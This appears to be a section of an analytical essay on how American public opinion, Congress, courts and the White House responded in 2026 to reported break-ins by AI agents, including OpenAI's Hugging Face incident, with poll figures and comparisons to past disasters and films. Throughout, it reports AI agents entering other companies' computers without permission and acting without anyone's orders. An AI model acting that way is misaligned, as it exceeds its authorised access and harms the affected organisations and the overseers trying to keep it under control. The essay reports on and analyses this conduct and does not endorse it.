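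Two other polls also put the most worried group at about a third of the country. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but only 38 percent were "very" concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll in which 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction and 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, more than saw a high risk to jobs. Such break-ins had happened that summer and may have affected the answers, though people had feared hackers long before.

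### Warnings, jobs and an election

The Politico interviews began nearly eight weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, but only one day after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called on AI companies to slow down together. Earlier that month an Anthropic researcher had quit, claiming that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all." Polls taken in mid-September therefore mostly measure a response to warnings. The break-ins may have partly prompted those warnings, in which case the incidents affected the public through the executives, and no poll could separate the effect of the incidents from that of the warnings.

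Worry about jobs was also growing before July. Birnbaum reports that in March, 70 percent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, 14 points more than a year earlier. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people who thought AI would take jobs were also more pessimistic about AI in other ways, so fear of unemployment may have raised the figures on other dangers.

The third complication is the midterm election on 3 November. AI investors had put tens of millions of dollars into the campaign, and candidates were arguing about data centers in their districts. The parties had already moved apart on AI by June. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) shows concern rising from 45 percent in 2023 to 63 percent among liberal Democrats and falling 14 points among conservative Republicans. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to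 worry about AI ending humanity* shows a 19-point rise among liberals, close to Pew's 18 points. The questions differ, but the similar results suggest that much of the rise happened before any agent broke into anything.

However, American politics can't be the whole explanation. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain, which has no midterm campaign, after a week of warnings about AI.

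### Action

At the end of July, dozens of public interest groups, progressive organizations and academics asked Congress to investigate OpenAI, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California, asking the court to bar the company's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". Nobody could have brought such a suit over the fictional scenario *AI 2027* or a test confined to an imaginary company.

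Ordinary people seem to have done much less. A caption in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes "a small group" with signs outside City Hall when the New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety in early October. Six weeks after Three Mile Island, at least 65,000 people marched in Washington. But the break-ins did not frighten any neighborhood, and the groups that want to pause AI had far less experience than the antinuclear movement.

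People may also doubt that they can do anything. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know." The AP quoted him alongside a poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Witte's terms, he sees a serious threat and no remedy he could carry out, much as viewers of *Threads* did.

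### Policy

Members of Congress began citing the break-ins almost at once to support their AI proposals. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited OpenAI's disclosure when they introduced their kill-switch bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, used the incident to argue for more resources for the government's AI testing center. After Anthropic's disclosure, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called for hearings and a vote on the oversight bill she had written with Obernolte, writing that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system".

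Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI with a letter of 9 September, and used recent warnings about human extinction to strengthen the inquiry (Kapko 2026, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*). Three weeks later he chaired a hearing titled "Rogue AI", at which OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to appear (Liu 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Hawley wanted developers to pay for the damage their systems cause. Senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead.

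Hawley had been proposing AI laws since 2023, and the break-ins gave him a new argument for them. The environmental groups that Birkland studied used the Exxon Valdez spill in the same way, and oil companies stayed away from hearings, as Altman did. The Federal Trade Commission confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

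The White House kept to the voluntary approach it had chosen before the break-ins. An executive order in June had asked developers to let the government review their most powerful models before release. President Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax", met technology executives on 29 September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. The accord has no legal force, but it goes further than anything that followed *Slaughterbots* or *The AI Doc* in Washington. Most Americans want more from the companies. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent said they would require AI developers to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed them down.

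Congress took 87 days to act on thalidomide. It can't act as quickly on the break-ins, because 87 days from OpenAI's disclosure is 16 October and the House is in recess until November. But the oil spill law of 1990 took more than a year, so the lack of a law after three months doesn't mean the break-ins won't lead to one.

### How long worry about AI has lasted

Earlier polls give some idea of how the concern of September 2026 might change, since fear of extinction seems to rise and fall with the news. In 2023, the year of a well-known open letter calling for a pause in AI development, YouGov asked 20,810 Americans how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Forty-six percent were very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024 the share was 36 percent, according to MarketingProfs. It rose again during 2025, before any of the break-ins.

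General unease about AI has lasted longer. The share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38 percent in 2022 to 52 percent in 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and has stayed within two points of that for three years. No AI film has come near a lasting gain of 14 points. The cause was probably a product that millions of people could try for themselves and that employers and schools then began to use, rather than a story or an accident. If agents keep breaking into companies, concern about them may last too, but concern over a single summer's incidents could fade as quickly as the cranberry scare of 1959.

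### Did real harm succeed where fiction had failed?

The case that it did rests mostly on the response in Congress. Within ten weeks, a modest break-in with no deaths led to a Senate hearing, an inquiry, a lawsuit and a bipartisan bill. Decades of robot films and several years of staged tests had produced less. Branch argues that warnings about such systems had often stayed in technical reports and tabletop exercises, and that lawmakers had treated the danger as a future concern. After July, defenders of the existing rules could no longer call the danger hypothetical.

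The opposing view is that the response came largely from people who were already involved. Company leaders set the terms of the September debate, advocacy groups wrote the letters, and the president let the companies supervise themselves. Landymore reports that 48 percent of Americans in the Politico poll wanted to pause development, but few of them appear to have acted on that view. Both descriptions are accurate, because the incidents drew attention and got Congress to discuss the problem but led to little mass action and few binding rules. The same was true of *The Day After*, but the break-ins also left evidence that investigators and a court can keep examining after the coverage ends.

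### The Terminator as a reference point

Some people understood the news through films. Theusch told the Associated Press about *The Terminator*, in which "the robots came back and killed everybody", and added that "people relate to that". In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Boston 25 News), the agency's reporters wrote that the danger of AI escaping human control had once been "the stuff of science fiction". Officials and executives also used the word "rogue", though it describes a film villain better than a program taking a test.

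The runaway technology and accountability frames, which spread after Three Mile Island with help from *The China Syndrome*, appeared again in July. Delangue invoked runaway technology when he joked that he was going to San Francisco to talk to the "rogue agent". The groups that wrote to Congress focused on accountability and blamed OpenAI's choices about the test. Hawley took the same view, which he summed up as "if you break it, you pay for it." The accountability frame does not depend on films about robots, and it has been more useful to lawmakers because it identifies someone they can regulate.

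The films' influence on what people fear also looks limited. About ten weeks after AI agents attacked a company without orders from anyone, Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, autonomous AI agents harming humanity or humans using AI to do it. Thirty-three percent chose the agents and 52 percent chose the humans. If *The Terminator* had determined how Americans understood the break-ins, most should have chosen the agents.
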